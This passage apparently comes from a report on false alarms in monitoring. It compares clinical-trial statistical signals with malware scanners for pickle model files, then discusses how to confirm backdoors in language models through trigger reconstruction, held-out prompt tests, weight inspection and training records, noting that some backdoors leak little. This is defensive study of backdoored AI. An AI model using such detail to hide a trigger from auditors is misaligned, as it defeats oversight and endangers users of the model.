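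An Applied Clinical Trials article on fraud detection, also from CluePoints, reports nearly 30,000 signals on continuous measurements across 786 studies. Study teams judged 32% of them to be issues. The article gives an average of about 18 signals per study, but the totals give 38. It doesn't explain the difference, though 18 could be the median if a few studies produced a great many signals. Going by the totals, studies averaged about 12 signals that their teams judged to be issues and 26 that they did not. An issue may be carelessness rather than fraud, so the positive predictive value for fraud alone must be lower than 32%, probably much lower.

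de Viron (2025) reports in *Central Monitoring is Uncovering Emerging Quality Risks in Clinical Trials* that teams in 861 studies investigated only 52% of statistical signals and judged 41% of those to be issues, or about 21% of all signals. Many of the remaining signals may not be false alarms, however. Sometimes a site corrects a problem informally and nobody records an issue. Sometimes the team wrongly dismisses the signal, for instance by attributing low body temperatures to cold weather.

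Teams also dismiss signals of low variation in blood pressure because each reading is within the normal range, a tendency the fraud-detection article describes too. This is a serious weakness because too little variation was one of the main signs of fraud in the stroke trial. A low confirmation rate could therefore mean that the software raises too many alarms or that teams investigate too few of them properly. Independent audits of a random sample of dismissed signals would help distinguish the two.

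The share of correct flags also depends on what counts as a problem. In one trial that Cragg and colleagues reviewed, visitors found a problem at 11 of 12 flagged sites, but a serious problem at only one.

Few sources document these costs. Applied Clinical Trials' *Industry Trends* (2023) reports that research organisations took an average of 35 days to close a signal. A quarter of them averaged less than 16 days and another quarter more than 74. These figures are elapsed time, not hours of work, and some organisations keep a signal open until the data improve. Cragg and colleagues found a few reports of savings from fewer site visits, but none of the 30 reports in their review gave detailed costs for developing and running the statistical monitoring.

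### How model repositories handle alerts

The public evidence from model repositories concerns malicious code in model files, not behaviour learned in training. Many models are stored in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened. Scanners look for functions that an attacker might use, but harmless models use some of them too.

Hugging Face displays the results of several companies' scanners beside the files it hosts. VirusTotal (2025), which joined that October, says its results help users understand the risks before they download anything. Protect AI also takes part, and its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the intent, but Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code found in model weights isn't always malicious. Labels leave the decision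 to the user, so a false alarm does much less harm than wrongly removing the model would.

Most of these alarms seem to be false. JFrog (2025), which sells a competing scanner, analysed the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scans and judged more than 96% of them to be harmless. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four scanners on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, but only eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined the 21 files marked "unsafe" in a sample of popular recent repositories and found no malicious behaviour in them. All three teams were presenting their own scanners, so they had reason to emphasise the failings of existing ones, but their results agree closely.

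One cause of these false alarms is a common Python function, getattr, which looks up part of a program by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but it also helps rebuild popular image-recognition models when someone loads them. Qin and colleagues therefore examine how a model uses a suspicious function, not just whether it contains one. Their scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless models in an earlier test. But if eight models in 10,000 were malicious, even a 0.7% false-alarm rate would produce about 70 false alarms for eight correct ones.

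Ali and Case instead run each model in a controlled environment and watch for harmful actions, such as sending data to an outside computer. On a set of 336 files, this raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless ones but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, mostly because their code did nothing harmful when it ran. The method also caught five of the eight malicious models among the 10,000. Ali and Case recommend using it alongside scanners that only read the file. A two-stage test requires methods that make different kinds of mistake, and these two do, because running a file can show that a suspicious function is harmless. At their average speed, running only the 565 flagged models would take about three hours, compared with about two days for all 10,000.

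Too many warnings can make people ignore all of them. JFrog says that more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face were labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and that users disregarded the label. JFrog gives no measurements of user behaviour, but the claim is plausible. Of the 8,859 files with scan results that Qin and colleagues examined, 34% were marked "caution", and a warning that appears on a third of files does little to help users choose between them.

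"Safe" labels can be wrong too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that Hugging Face labelled test attacks "Safe" even though none of its scanners could read their format. Ali and Case found a real malicious model that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. In the three days after its upload, people downloaded it 108 times and none of the site's scanners detected it.

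### What a false alarm costs a developer

Microsoft banned Mattia Astorino, the developer of Material Theme, from its marketplace. The ban removed all his extensions, which had more than 13 million installations between them, and Microsoft also uninstalled the theme from users' computers. Astorino said that nobody had contacted him before or after the ban, and that the problem was an outdated component he could have fixed in 30 seconds. A short query, like those a trial monitor sends to a hospital, might have prevented most of the damage.

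Honest developers may also have to change how they work to avoid setting off scanners. Microsoft (2025) advised publishers not to obfuscate their code, because obfuscation makes false alarms more likely and can slow reviews. Similarly, if a scanner flagged models trained with unusual learning rates or very repetitive data, developers might avoid these even when they had good reasons to use them.

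False alarms can also delay a release when a company tests its own models. Suppose it runs ten tests on each of 20 checkpoints, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Repeating the test with new prompts would rule out most alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by something unusual and harmless about the model. Trial teams take five weeks on average to close a signal, and if the company took as long to resolve such an alarm, the release would be five weeks late.

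An accusation of hostile intent, like the one DeepSeek faced after the CrowdStrike study, may be harder to dispel than a mistaken malware report, because no further test of the model's responses could disprove the intent.

### What could confirm a flag

In the stroke trial, the blood samples were convincing because they were a different kind of evidence from the statistics that had raised suspicion. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a working trigger, which anyone with access to the model can try. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a detector that reconstructs a trigger and the response it produces. Its detection score is the share of ordinary prompts on which adding the trigger produces that response, so a high score also demonstrates the backdoor.

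An inspector should check a candidate trigger on new prompts, since the search picks whichever candidate did best on the old ones. Suppose a model writes insecure code on 18 of 20 new prompts with the candidate and on 2 of 20 without it. If the responses are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how searching a model's weights could help an auditor choose phrases to test. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the paper's method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the model. The auditor could then run the model on likely phrases containing that word. This test is essential because the method also recovered the trigger from a model whose backdoor no longer worked.

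Even a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. Clean models have jailbreaks, and some developers plant a harmless fingerprint, a secret phrase with a fixed reply, so that they can later prove a model is theirs. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these fingerprints. If a scanner did find one, the inspector would have to judge it by what it makes the model do.

Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence than finding one. Microsoft's scanner relies on the idea that a poisoned model will leak its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this idea by collecting 512 texts that their Voldemort model generated without a prompt. Only one text related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. They did not run the full scanner, but the result suggests that a model may leak very little about a backdoor activated by a subject and a tone. Suppose a search finds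 a working trigger in half of all backdoored models and never in a clean one. If it finds nothing in a model with an 8.1% probability of being backdoored, that probability falls only to 4.2%.

The poisoned data would be stronger evidence, because it could show how the model learned the behaviour. If investigators found training examples that paired the trigger with insecure code, they could retrain the model without them and see whether the backdoor disappeared. Retraining is practical for a small fine-tuning run but very expensive for pretraining. Training records could also show who added the examples and when, which would help distinguish an attack from an accident.

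Records could also help an innocent supplier. Astorino complained that Microsoft never asked for his original source code, which would have been much easier to check than the obfuscated version. A model developer who had kept full training records could offer them to investigators, though searching them would take far longer than reading the code of a colour theme.
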